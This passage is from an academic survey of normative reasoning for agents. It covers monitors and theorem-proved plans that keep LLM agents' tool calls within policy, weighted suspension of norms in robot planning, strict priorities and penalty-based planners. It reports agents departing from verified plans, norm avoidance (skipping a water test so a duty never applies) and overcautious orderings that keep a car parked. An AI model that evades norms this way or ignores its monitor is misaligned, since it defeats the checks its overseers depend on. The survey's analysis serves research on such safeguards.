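Suppose one rule requires the call after a cancellation to be a refund, and a second rule forbids refunds without approval. If an agent without approval proposes to cancel an order, the monitor allows the call because it doesn't permanently violate either rule. The agent then has no permitted next call, because the first rule allows only a refund and the second forbids it. ContrAgent tests whether all its contracts can be satisfied together, but these two pass because an agent that gets approval first can comply with both.

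Checking the whole plan in advance would reveal the problem. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its plan as a small program with branches. A theorem prover then checks every path through the program to confirm that each call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that it obeys the policy. In one example, the prover rejects a plan that cancels a flight reservation without first checking whether the passenger has already flown. It can also enforce follow-up duties that no prefix of a plan can violate, such as reading a file back after writing it.

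But an agent might not follow a verified plan. He and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on 50 airline tasks and counted 13 violations when the plan was unverified and 10 when a verifier had checked it. A version that assembled plans from ready-made procedures had 12, even though 65 of its 68 plans passed verification, so most of these violations probably occurred because the agent departed from the plan. Adding a monitor that checks each call reduced the number to zero.

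The complete system had no violations on any of the 207 tasks with any of the four models. The plan also helped agents recover after a block. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks, compared with 64% without safeguards, at about two and a half times the cost. But on a set of longer file and document tasks, its completion rate fell from 30% to 19%. Most of the tasks it completed there without safeguards involved a violation.

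He and colleagues count violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so their count of zero does not by itself show that the agent followed the written policy. While auditing the results, they corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. Any mistakes they did not find would let the agent break the written policy without adding to the count.

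## Planning when the norms cannot all be kept

A model checker can report that no plan complies with every norm, but the robot still has to act. Kasenberg defines a norm conflict as any situation in which the probability of obeying all the norms together is zero. By this definition the cleaning robot is almost always in conflict, because G roomsClean requires the rooms to be clean at all times and the person it lives with keeps making messes.

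### Normative explosion

Standard deontic logic cannot guide a robot whose duties conflict. Suppose the robot must be in the kitchen now to mop up a leak (O p) and must also be in the nursery now to watch a child (O q). As in the gentle murder, the two duties together imply an obligation to do the impossible, O(p ∧ q), which in turn implies that every action is obligatory, including flooding the nursery. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this *normative explosion*.

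A logic can avoid the explosion by giving up one of these steps. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) does not allow obligations over combinations of acts, so O(p ∧ q) is not a formula of its logic. The robot then has two obligations and cannot fulfil both, but nothing else follows from the conflict. This does not settle which room the robot should go to.

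Planning with LTL formulas avoids deontic explosion because the formulas contain no obligation operator. But when norms conflict, a planner that maximizes the probability of compliance still cannot choose between policies, because every policy has zero probability of satisfying all the norms.

### Suspending a norm at a cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz break the tie by giving each norm a positive weight, w, and letting the agent ignore the norm one step at a time. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also chooses, for each norm, to *keep* or *suspend* it. If it keeps the norm, the norm's automaton reads the next state as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current position, as though the step had not happened, and the agent pays w. The *violation cost* of a trace is the discounted total:

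cost = Σ γᵗ · (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

The discount factor γ is less than 1, and Kasenberg and Scheutz use 0.99. With that value, a suspension now is penalized by the full weight, while one 100 steps later is penalized by about 37% of it.

Suspension keeps the automaton for G roomsClean from getting stuck after the first dirty step. The robot incurs a penalty for that step, and the automaton stays in its "satisfied so far" state. Each further dirty step adds to the penalty, so the robot has a reason to clean up quickly.

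The planner works as follows:

1. It combines the model of the world with the automata of all the norms, in the same way as for a single formula. An extra state before the first one lets the agent suspend norms at the very first step.
2. It finds the accepting end components, where the agent can stay forever and satisfy every norm, apart from the steps it pays to suspend.
3. Within each component, it uses *value iteration* to find the cheapest behaviour. This starts with a guess at the cost V(s) of each state and repeatedly replaces it with the lowest value, over all actions, of Σ P(s, a, s′) · (weight suspended + γ V(s′)), until the numbers settle.
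4. It runs value iteration again on the remaining states to find the cheapest way into a component. States that cannot reach one keep the highest possible cost, the sum of all the weights divided by 1 − γ, so the agent avoids them.

The lowest-penalty behaviour inside a component may never visit a position that the automaton has to visit infinitely often. For example, a robot that must keep returning to its dock could put off returning forever. Kasenberg and Scheutz can prevent this by making the agent act randomly now and then. In practice they got better results by discarding all but the lowest-penalty actions and searching for accepting components again, which was enough in every domain they tried.

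In the planner's model, the robot chooses to keep or suspend a norm before it knows how its action will turn out. If it keeps N1 and the person then drops crumbs, the automaton would stay in "violated" for good. To recover from such outcomes, the robot decides again at every step which past steps to count as suspended. It can count N1 as suspended at the step when the crumbs fell, take a penalty of 1 and carry on. To make this decision, it considers every automaton position that some sequence of past choices could have produced, and picks the one with the lowest sum of past penalties and expected future penalties. It stores the lowest-penalty way of reaching each position, so it does not have to search the whole history again. The penalties that the planner computes in advance do not allow for these revisions, so they can be higher than those the robot ends up with.

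### The robot's four scenarios

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on the cleaning robot, with these weights:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| N1: keep the rooms clean | 1 |
| N2: do not be damaged | 200 |
| N3: do not injure humans or let them be injured | 40,000 |
| N4: do not talk to humans while they are speaking | 5 |

There are two rooms. At each step, the person changes rooms with probability 0.125 and makes a harmless mess with probability 0.2.

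In the first scenario, the robot's only norm is N1. It cannot keep the rooms clean at every step, and it has to recharge because it would never clean again with an empty battery. It vacuums as long as it can, then docks and incurs a penalty for the dirt that accumulates in the meantime.

The second scenario adds N2 and a puddle that would damage the robot. The puddle evaporates in three steps, so waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701, compared with 200 for vacuuming it. The robot therefore waits, and if the person makes a mess in the other room, it cleans that up while the puddle dries.

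In the third scenario, broken glass on the floor will damage the robot if it vacuums the glass up and injure the person if they enter the room. The robot now also has N3 and cannot warn anyone. Leaving the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, compared with 200 for vacuuming it up, so the robot vacuums.

The fourth scenario has all four norms, and the robot can give a warning, but the person is on the phone. Reaching the person takes one step, after which the call is still going on with probability 0.8. If the robot gives the warning and then leaves the glass on the floor forever, the expected cost is:

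5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

This is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

These results show that the planner does what the weights imply. They are weaker evidence that the weights are right, because Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights by hand and judged the four outcomes by their own sense of what the robot should do.

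### What the discount factor decides

The 103.96 consists almost entirely of the cost of a floor that stays dirty forever, and that cost depends on γ. The following calculation is not in the paper. With γ = 0.995 and the same weights, warning the person and leaving the glass costs:

5 × 0.995 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.995) = 3.98 + 200 = 203.98

Vacuuming still carries a penalty of 200, so the robot now lets itself be damaged instead of interrupting the call. The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.9949, even though each norm matters as much as before. A designer who picked 0.995 as a round number would have no warning that it reverses the robot's behaviour.

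Discounting also gives distant harm little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an injury 1,055 steps from now counts for less than one dirty step now. If a step lasts a second, that injury is less than 18 minutes away. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting future wrongs is debatable. They use it because it keeps the total penalty for an infinite trace finite, and they find the alternatives unsatisfactory too. A planner with a fixed horizon ignores everything beyond it, and one that minimizes the average penalty per step over an infinite run ignores every temporary violation, since a single injury does not change that average.

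A discount factor is easier to defend as an estimate of how long the robot will run. A value of 0.99 fits a robot whose job has a 1% chance of ending at each step and so lasts about 100 steps on average. A household robot will run for much longer, which is a reason to use a value closer to 1 and then choose the weights again.

### One scale for injuries and dirty floors

Putting moral and household norms on one scale implies exchange rates between them, and some of the rates in the example look reasonable. A certain injury at the first step carries a penalty of 40,000, while violating the other three norms at every step forever carries a total penalty of 206/(1 − 0.99) = 20,600. So the robot would never choose a certain, immediate injury to avoid dirt, damage and rudeness, however much of them there was. With γ = 0.995, the second penalty rises to 41,200, so this is no longer guaranteed.

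Risks are more troubling. A floor that stays dirty forever carries a penalty of 100, the same as a 0.25% chance of an immediate injury, so the robot would accept a 0.2% chance of injuring someone to avoid that. Few owners would agree to this trade, but someone who chooses weights of 1 and 40,000 may not realize that they allow it.

The exchange rates also depend on the length of a step and on when labels are true. Weights apply per step, so halving the step length roughly doubles the penalty for a mess that lasts a minute, but doesn't change the penalty for an injury that takes up one step. The penalty of 200 for vacuuming the glass is correct if robotDamaged is true only at the step when the damage happens. If the label stayed true afterward, the penalty for the same damage would be 200/(1 − 0.99) = 20,000.

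### Deadlines and impossible duties

Counting suspended steps suits maintenance obligations, where each step in violation makes things worse, but it works badly for deadlines. Take the library norm, G(borrow → (¬due U return)), and a reader who borrows a book at step 1 that is due at step 4. If the reader returns it at step 5, suspending the norm at step 4 is enough, because the automaton then never registers the due date. The penalty is 0.99⁴ w, or about 0.96w. If the reader never returns the book, the smallest penalty is 0.99w, which comes from suspending the norm at step 1, as though the loan had never happened. Once the deadline has passed, returning the book therefore reduces the penalty by only 3% of the norm's weight, and only because of discounting. An author who wants the agent to return the book late rather than never can define a proposition, "overdue", that stays true until the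 return, and add the norm G ¬overdue, so that every overdue step adds its own penalty.

A duty without a deadline can do more damage if it becomes impossible. Suppose one of the robot's norms is F docked and someone has taken the dock away. Suspending the norm leaves its automaton in "waiting", which does not satisfy the formula however long the robot keeps suspending it. No accepting end component exists for the norms as a whole, so every state keeps the maximum cost and all policies tie again. The planner then has no basis for preferring policies that follow the norms the robot could still keep.

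Weighted suspension can handle some contrary-to-duty obligations, although *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) points out that Kasenberg and Scheutz do not discuss them. In the gentle murder case, let the prohibition on killing have weight v and the duty to kill gently, if one kills, have weight w. An agent that kills at one step incurs a penalty of v if it kills gently and v + w if it kills brutally, while an agent that does not kill incurs no penalty. Both norms therefore have their intended effect, whatever the weights are.

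### Growth with the number of norms

Each ordinary action has a separate version for every combination of norms kept and suspended, so four norms give 2⁴ = 16 versions and 20 norms give 1,048,576. The numbers of positions in the automata also multiply together. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that time and memory grow exponentially, and suggest looking for heuristics to pick out the norms likely to matter in a given situation.

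Many norms do not need the full method. If a norm has the form G p and p depends only on the current state, the penalty is always lowest when the norm is suspended at exactly the steps where p is false. The planner can therefore add a penalty of w for each such state, without using an automaton or choosing which steps to suspend. N1, N2 and N3 have this form, and so does N4 if it uses weak until. Only norms that depend on the history, such as deadlines, need the automaton and the choice of steps, and for those norms the number of suspended steps is a doubtful measure.

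The planner also needs to know the probability of every outcome. Some of the robot's choices would stay the same even if these probabilities were far off. In the third scenario, leaving the glass forever would carry a lower penalty than vacuuming it only if the person entered the room less than about once in 40,000 time steps. The choice in the fourth scenario is more sensitive to errors. Kasenberg and Scheutz's model assumes that warnings always work, which makes the penalty for warning the person 96.04 lower than the penalty for vacuuming. A 0.24% chance of an injury would cancel that difference, so the robot should vacuum if more than about one in 400 people would step on the glass despite being warned.

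### Minimum-violation planning

Roboticists were already working on the same problem under the name *minimum-violation planning*. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version in which each rule has a penalty and the planner minimizes the penalties. An early example is a car that has to leave its lane to pass a parked vehicle.

Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, give each formula a reward that the robot earns if its trace satisfies the formula, and look for the trace with the highest total. Their planner assumes that actions have deterministic results, and it finds the best trace in a single search instead of trying every subset of the formulas. But the robot earns each reward in full or not at all, so a robot with the norm G roomsClean loses the reward the first time a room is dirty and gains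 nothing by cleaning up.

*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, by Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), uses a weighted automaton to measure how far a car's route departs from rules such as "always travel in right lane". The method guarantees that the car reaches its destination while minimizing violations on the way. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe it as close to their own, since the automaton can skip a step for a penalty, but it uses finite traces and assumes a deterministic world. It also puts reaching the destination ahead of the rules, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent satisfies its norms as well as it can before it pursues any other goal.

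A cruder option is to discard norms until the rest are compatible. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) assumes that an agent in a conflict has to drop a norm permanently, and looks for the most important set of norms that do not conflict. This method suits two standing instructions that contradict each other, but it would be a poor choice for the cleaning robot, which would give up N1 altogether because it cannot always follow it.

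### Strict priorities

Designers who don't trust numerical weights to trade one norm off against another can rank the norms instead. Under a *lexicographic* ordering, the planner compares two plans on the most important norm and looks at the next norm only if they tie. If avoiding injury is the top norm, the planner always prefers a plan that injures no one to a plan that injures someone, however much cleaner the second plan leaves the room.

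Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use such an ordering for a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Signal temporal logic resembles LTL but also measures how badly a trace violates a formula. The car's norms, in order of importance, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in its lane. Halder and colleagues score five possible manoeuvres, where 0 means no violation:

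| Manoeuvre | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overtake, do not return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Overtake with the most progress, do not return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stay in the lane without colliding | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane and collide | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The rows are ordered from best to worst. Overtaking and returning ranks first even though it violates two norms, one more than staying in the lane without a collision.

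Halder and colleagues group violations into levels with whole-number scores, so that exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h can count as the same. With exact measurements, a plan with violations of 3.005 and 100 would beat one with 3.006 and 2, because the tiny difference in the more important norm would decide the comparison. A difference of 0.001 can still decide it when the two values fall on either side of a boundary between levels, but the designer at least chooses where the boundaries lie.

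Levels also let us turn the ranking back into a single number, which ordinary optimization software can handle. In this example, 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane gives the five manoeuvres scores of 5, 6, 7, 20 and 48. The lane score never exceeds 3, so it can never outweigh a difference of one level in progress. Weights can therefore reproduce a strict ranking as long as every violation has a maximum and comes in fixed steps.

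Halder and colleagues intend their planner as a last resort, for when the car has found no compliant plan and could not repair a non-compliant one. A safety operator or a verification system should approve the deliberate violation before the car carries it out. If neither does, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

A ranking may also leave some norms tied or unranked. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines a *rulebook* as a set of rules, each measuring the degree of violation, with a priority order that allows ties. Designers then don't have to invent a ranking between, say, noise and litter. But Halder and colleagues note that the planner may return several plans that the rulebook cannot compare, and something else has to choose among them.

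### The car that never leaves the garage

Strict priorities work badly when actions have uncertain results. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) imagine a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Because any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, a strict ordering keeps the car parked forever, whatever its other norms and its passengers require. Grouping risks into levels, as Halder and colleagues do, would not help, because they reserve level 0 for a violation of exactly zero.

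Neufeld and colleagues relax the strict ordering by multiplying each norm's compliance score by a number b raised to the power of the norm's rank, then adding up the results. With b = 10, a norm of rank 2 counts ten times as much as one of rank 1, so the planner will accept a small increase in violations of the rank-2 norm if violations of the rank-1 norm fall by more than ten times as much. A large enough b restores the strict ordering.

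They tried different values of b in Pac-Man. The more important norm required the player to eat a ghost early in the game, and the less important one forbade eating any ghost that was not blue. Raising b improved compliance with the first norm only slightly and made compliance with the second much worse. This supports their case against strict orderings, at least in a game where chance makes some violations unavoidable. It does not identify the right b, so the designer has to choose this exchange rate too.

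Computing weights that enforce a strict ordering can also take a lot of memory. Neufeld and colleagues report that an earlier exact method needed up to 256 GB to find the weights for two norms in a fairly small environment.

A compromise is to weight norms within each priority level and order the levels strictly. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) uses this scheme for a robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one. Its higher-priority rule is not to leave the shop with anything it has not bought, and its lower-priority rule is to leave with as many of the items as possible. It buys the glasses and leaves the watch. The penalty counts objects instead of time steps, so stealing two items is twice as bad as stealing one. If its owner asks why it did not bring everything, the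 robot can describe the alternative, in which it would have stolen something, and explain that stealing is worse than leaving an item behind. However, the shop is deterministic, so the robot can predict with certainty whether it will break the higher-priority rule. If outcomes were uncertain, the strict ordering would have the same effect as in the garage.

### Norms that depend on uncertain facts

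An agent may also be unsure which norms apply. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, a car should move to the right if an emergency vehicle approaches (weight 1) and must not do so if there is a cyclist on that side (weight 2). It is certain that an emergency vehicle is approaching, but not whether there is a cyclist. Staying put will violate the norm of weight 1, while moving will violate either no norm or the norm of weight 2. Engesser and Ciabattoni compare the worst cases, so the car stays where it is.

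A planner that minimizes expected cost, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's does, would move over whenever the probability of a cyclist is below one half. The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody knows them. But it keeps the car in the ambulance's way even if the chance of a cyclist is one in a million. A strict ordering is overcautious in a similar way when it keeps a car in the garage.

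Engesser and Ciabattoni also show that rewording the norms in terms of what the car believes can remove the conflict. The car should move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and should not move right if it cannot rule one out. The two norms now never apply at the same time, so their relative weights no longer matter. If every norm depends only on the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are true, the decision that seems best to the agent is actually best. A MaxSAT solver, a standard kind of optimization software, can then find it. The method covers a single decision, so it cannot yet handle deadlines or plans with many steps.

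### Inferring the weights from behaviour

All these methods need someone to supply weights or priorities. Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, infer weights from the behaviour of people or other agents who already follow the norms. Given a set of LTL norms and some observed behaviour, their algorithm looks for the weights under which the best policy is closest to that behaviour. It measures the distance between this policy and the observed one by their relative entropy, which is zero when they choose every action with the same probability, and reduces it by gradient descent.

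Behaviour contains only limited information about weights. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes no decision, so an observer can recover at most their ratios, and often only a range for each ratio. If someone waits for the puddle to evaporate, an observer can infer that avoiding damage matters to them more than 2.97 times as much as a clean floor at each step, but they would wait whether the ratio was 3 or 3,000. If two norms never conflict in the observed behaviour, an observer cannot tell which matters more, and a designer most needs that answer for rare conflicts between serious norms.

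The result also depends on the assumed discount factor γ. If the weights of N1 and N4 are known to be 1 and 5, someone's choice to interrupt the phone call and leave the glass on the floor implies that N2 has a weight of at least 103.96 when γ = 0.99, and at least 203.98 when γ = 0.995.

People can also state their preferences directly. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) learns them from comparisons instead of observed behaviour, and comparisons can cover conflicts that nobody in the household has faced.

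## Weighing norms against goals and penalties

Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot puts its norms ahead of its other goals. Other planners measure goals and norms on the same scale, so the agent may break a norm when reaching a goal is worth more than the penalty.

### Goals, penalties and overlapping actions

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents*, describe an agent that plans for a rescue team after an earthquake. Their model has three main ingredients:

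- An *action* has preconditions, effects and a duration. Building a shelter takes 4 time units. The preconditions have to stay true throughout, and the effects appear only at the end.
- A *goal* is a set of facts with a value. Running a hospital, which needs medics, water and medicine, is worth 25. Organising a survivors' camp, which needs a secured area and a shelter, is worth 18.
- A *norm* is an obligation or prohibition with a triggering action, a target action, a deadline and a penalty. For 3 time units after detecting a shock, the agent must not start building a shelter. The penalty is 5.

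Actions can overlap, so the agent can fetch medicine during an evacuation. Two actions cannot start at the same instant, and they cannot overlap if the preconditions or effects of one contradict those of the other. Because actions take time, the designer has to decide whether a norm concerns starting an action or completing it. For example, the agent violates a ban on blocking the main road only if it starts and finishes the blocking action within the forbidden period, since the road stays open until the action ends.

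Each trigger creates a separate instance of the norm with its own deadline, so two instances do not merge as the two library loans did in LTL. The value of a plan is then:

utility = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n)

The first sum is the total value of the goals the plan achieves, and the second is the total penalty for the norm instances it violates.

Shams and colleagues generate plans with answer set programming. One rule lets the solver start any action at any time. Other rules derive the effects of those actions and mark each norm instance as fulfilled or violated. Constraints discard every candidate in which a precondition fails, conflicting actions overlap, or no goal is achieved. The remaining answer sets correspond exactly to the possible plans, and a final statement makes the solver pick those with the highest utility.

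For the earthquake, they show three plans. One achieves only the hospital and scores 25. Another achieves both goals but starts the shelter too soon after two shock detections, so it scores 43 − 5 − 5 = 33. The best plan waits, achieves both goals without a violation and scores 43. (As printed, building a shelter also requires that no shock has been detected. This would rule out both camp plans, because evacuation requires a detected shock and no action ever clears it. A later version of the scenario drops the condition.)

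### The penalty at which the best plan changes

Waiting makes the penalty irrelevant in that scenario, so consider a variation in which the agent cannot wait. The area is already evacuated and secured. The agent detects a shock at time 1, so it must not start building at times 1, 2 or 3. The camp has to be ready by time 7, which means starting by time 3. With a penalty of c, the possible plans are:

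| Plan | Value of goals | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 25 | 25 |
| Hospital and camp | 43 | 43 − c |
| Camp only | 18 | 18 − c |

The agent builds the shelter if 43 − c is more than 25, so the best plan changes at a penalty of c = 18. With the original penalty of 5, the agent builds the shelter and scores 38. The hospital's value doesn't affect the threshold because both leading plans include the hospital. If the agent detected a second shock before it started building, building would violate two instances of the norm, and the threshold would fall to 9 per instance.

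However, a high penalty does not guarantee compliance. Suppose c is 100 and there is no medicine, so the hospital is impossible. The only plan left is to build the camp, with a utility of −82. The agent builds it anyway, because the model counts a sequence of actions as a plan only if it achieves at least one goal. Doing nothing would score 0 but does not count as a plan, so a designer who wants penalties to deter the agent has to add it as an option.

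The solver also considers only plans up to a maximum length, which Shams and colleagues currently find by experiment. If the limit were 7 time units, the solver would miss the plan that starts building at time 4 and finishes at time 8. A violation would then look necessary even if the camp had no deadline.

A third problem is that the agent's own actions trigger its norms. In the earthquake scenario, the agent must stop the water supply within 2 time units of detecting poison or incur a penalty of 10. Neither goal requires a poison test, so testing can never raise the agent's utility and may lower it, which leaves the agent no reason to test the water. This is an example of *norm avoidance*, in which an agent keeps a norm from applying instead of complying with it.

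### From temporal logic to a planner

Many agent designs check possible plans against the norms in a separate step, before the agent decides what to pursue. Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, objects that this explores the possible outcomes twice, and makes the norms part of the search for a plan. Her main example is a courier who delivers pizzas by motorbike in Barcelona. Each norm has four conditions and an optional time limit:

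| Condition | Role | Norm against speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Activation (a) | Starts the norm | The courier is riding |
| Maintenance (m) | Must hold while the norm is active | The speed is within the limit |
| Discharge (d) | Ends the norm | The courier gets off the bike |
| Repair (r) | Makes up for a violation, within t steps if there is a time limit | The courier pays a fine and gets off the bike |

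Deadlines fit the same scheme. For a delivery, m means "not yet late" and d means "delivered", so the requirement m U d has the same form as the library template ¬due U return.

Once active, a norm instance is *discharged* if m holds until d. If m fails first, the instance is *violated*. A repair then discharges it, and if the time limit passes without one, it has *failed*. Leaving out the variables for people and places, the LTL formula for avoiding failure is:

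G ¬a ∨ (¬a U (a ∧ (m U d))) ∨ (¬a U (a ∧ (m U (¬m ∧ F≤t r))))

F≤t r means that r happens within t steps. The formula is true if the norm never starts, if the agent complies until the discharge, or if the agent violates the norm and repairs the violation in time.

Panagiotidi gives these formulas to TLPLAN, an existing planner that searches forward from the initial state. At each step, TLPLAN works out which part of the formula still has to come true, and it abandons a partial plan once the formula is false. She changed the planner to treat the trace as finished when a plan reaches the goal. Any "until" or "eventually" that is still unfulfilled then becomes false, and the planner rejects the plan.

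The planner treats repairs, such as paying a fine, as ordinary actions with costs. A fine costs 30, and a late delivery adds 10 penalty points. The planner minimizes a sum of time, fines and penalty points, weighted by the designer, so it can compare a slow legal route with a fast illegal one that ends with a fine. It can also add the payment to the illegal route, whereas a filter that checked finished plans could only reject that route for its unpaid fine.

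The norms do little to narrow the search. The pizza norms have no time limits, so a repair could still follow any violation. A partial plan with a violation therefore never makes the formula false, and the planner can reject it only at the end. Panagiotidi acknowledges that "eventually" requirements are essentially useless for guiding TLPLAN's search.

Her formula also records too few violations. She originally wanted a repaired norm to become active again, but argues that LTL cannot express such a cycle. Her simplified version does not count a second violation of a norm that is already violated, so a courier who has sped once can speed for the rest of the ride without further penalty. LTL can express a somewhat better formula, G(¬m → F≤t r), which requires a repair after every violation, although one repair can count for several violations. The printed formula also lacks an outer G, so it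 checks only the first time an instance becomes active. This does no harm in the example, because the courier has no action for getting back on the bike.

### Penalty points and emergencies

In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) attach penalties to labelled rules. A separate statement gives the points for breaking each rule, which can depend on how badly the agent breaks it. In their traffic example, one rule forbids driving more than 5 mph over the limit where the limit is below 55 mph. The penalty is 1 point for less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph and 3 points for 20 mph or more.

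Rules can have exceptions and priorities, and the planner first works out which rules apply at each step. It then adds up the points for every applicable rule that the agent breaks. A car that enters a "Do not enter" street at 45 mph, where the limit is 15, breaks two rules and gets 6 points.

Whoever controls the agent declares whether the situation is an emergency. If it is not, the planner minimizes the total penalty and uses travel time only to break ties. In an emergency, it prioritizes travel time. On one trip, the ordinary plan took 67 time units, including a stop for a school bus, and incurred no penalty. The emergency plan took 30 time units and incurred 15 penalty points for speeding and entering the closed street.

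Some rules hold even in an emergency. Tummala and Inclezan give a high penalty, such as 50 points, to the rules about crossing pedestrians and stopped school buses, then add a constraint that rejects any plan with such a penalty. The rule against crossing on a red light has a penalty of only 3 points, and the constraint doesn't cover it, so in an emergency the car would run a red light to save one unit of time.

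They compared their planner with an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, which ignored the rules in its "risky" mode and took the plan with the fewest steps. One test domain was a building with nine rooms, where the agent had to deal with locked doors, fires and contamination. The other was a street map with 14 locations. The table gives the range of average run times across scenarios:

| Domain | Earlier planner | New planner | After optimization |
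|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | 2.3–3.4 s | 0.15–0.42 s | not reported |
| Traffic with 6 speeds, 10 scenarios | 0.6–1.8 s | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s |
| Traffic with 11 speeds, 3 scenarios | 0.6–1.2 s | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s |

The optimization considered only rules about actions the agent can physically carry out at that step. The earlier planner computed plans faster in traffic because it did not optimize driving speeds, but its plans were worse. In one emergency scenario, it kept driving while pedestrians were crossing, whereas the new planner stopped for them. Taking several seconds to plan on a 14-location map is still too slow for a moving car that has to replan.

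### A fine or a fee

The main objection to assigning penalties to norm violations is that the planner can't distinguish a speeding fine from a road toll of the same amount. It subtracts both from the value of the trip, although only the toll buys permission. The line from Chief Joseph that opens Panagiotidi's thesis, "I will obey every law, or submit to the penalty," fits such an agent well.

In the earthquake example, the agent does not build the shelter when the penalty is 20. If someone raises the camp's value from 18 to 100, it builds, although starting so soon after a shock is as dangerous as before. Panagiotidi suggests that an agent with a 50% chance of escaping detection could halve its repair costs, though she adds that some agents may care less about detection. Halving the penalty from 20 to 10 also makes the agent build, because 33 is more than 25.

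The objection is weaker when paying makes up for the violation, as with a compensatory obligation. A library may be content with readers who keep books late and pay for the extra days. The objection is much stronger when the person harmed gets nothing from the payment, such as a worker injured while building the shelter.

There are three main replies, each of which takes some norms off the price scale. A *hard constraint* removes every plan that violates the norm. *Strict priority* compares plans on their violations first and on their goals only if they tie. With *emergency-only violation*, the norm is a hard constraint until a person declares an emergency, and then no longer counts. In the earthquake example, the four approaches give these results:

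| Approach | Penalty 5 | Penalty 20 | Penalty 20, hospital impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced norm | Builds | Does not build | Builds |
| Hard constraint | Does not build | Does not build | Finds no plan |
| Strict priority for norms | Does not build | Does not build | Builds |
| Emergency-only, no emergency | Does not build | Does not build | Finds no plan |
| Emergency-only, emergency declared | Builds | Builds | Builds |

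Hard constraints give the most reliable protection, but they fail when norms conflict. Shams and colleagues argue against using them for every norm, partly because an agent may have to break one norm to comply with a more important one. Strict priority still finds a plan in such cases, but it gives up any goal, however valuable, to avoid the slightest violation. Its entry in the last column comes from the requirement that a plan achieve at least one goal, without which the agent would choose to do nothing.

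An emergency rule leaves the decision to an accountable person. Tummala and Inclezan's version is more permissive than the one in the table because their planner treats the goal as fixed. If the goal were to have both the hospital and the camp by time 7, the planner would build the shelter in either mode, because every plan that reaches that goal breaks the norm and penalties only rank the plans that reach it. A planner can therefore give penalties priority over time without giving norms priority over goals.

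Shams and colleagues also suggest raising the penalty each time an agent repeats a violation. If the penalty rose from 5 to 10 and then 20, an agent that faced the same choice three times would build twice and then stop. This limits how often the agent violates the norm, but it doesn't prevent the first violations.

Weighing a norm's penalty against the planner's goals works when the penalty compensates the people affected, but a few norms against serious harm need hard constraints. Tummala and Inclezan's planner comes close to combining the two methods this way, although the red-light rule shows that someone still has to classify each norm correctly.

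### Justifying a plan

A planner that maximizes utility can explain its choice only by showing that the chosen plan has a higher utility, such as 38 rather than 25. Tummala and Inclezan's labels also record which rule the agent broke, at which step, and the penalty in points. People can then see what the agent did wrong, but not what purpose the violation served.

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, replace the numbers with preferences and arguments, for settings where people need to understand the agent's choice. They create one argument for the plan, one for each achievable goal and one for each norm that the plan triggers. The arguments attack one another as follows:

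- A goal that the plan does not achieve attacks the plan.
- A norm that the plan violates attacks the plan.
- Two goals, two norms, or a goal and a norm attack each other if they conflict.

An attack fails if the agent prefers the argument under attack to the attacker. An argument is accepted if all its successful attackers are rejected, and rejected if at least one of them is accepted. When arguments attack each other, there may be several consistent ways to accept and reject them. A plan is *justified* if it is accepted in at least one of the ways that accept as many arguments as possible.

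One plan achieves both the hospital and the camp by building too soon after the shock. The prohibition attacks this plan, and the prohibition and the camp goal attack each other. If we accept the camp goal, we reject the prohibition, so the plan has no accepted attacker and is justified, with the camp as the reason for the violation. The hospital-only plan is also justified, because accepting the prohibition means rejecting the camp goal, the only goal this plan misses.

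To choose between justified plans, the agent compares their goals first and their violations second, so it chooses the building plan. If a designer reverses this order, the agent chooses the hospital instead. If the agent prefers the prohibition to the camp, the camp's attack on the prohibition fails and the building plan is no longer justified. A plan is also unjustified if it violates a norm that conflicts with nothing, because no argument can defend the violation.

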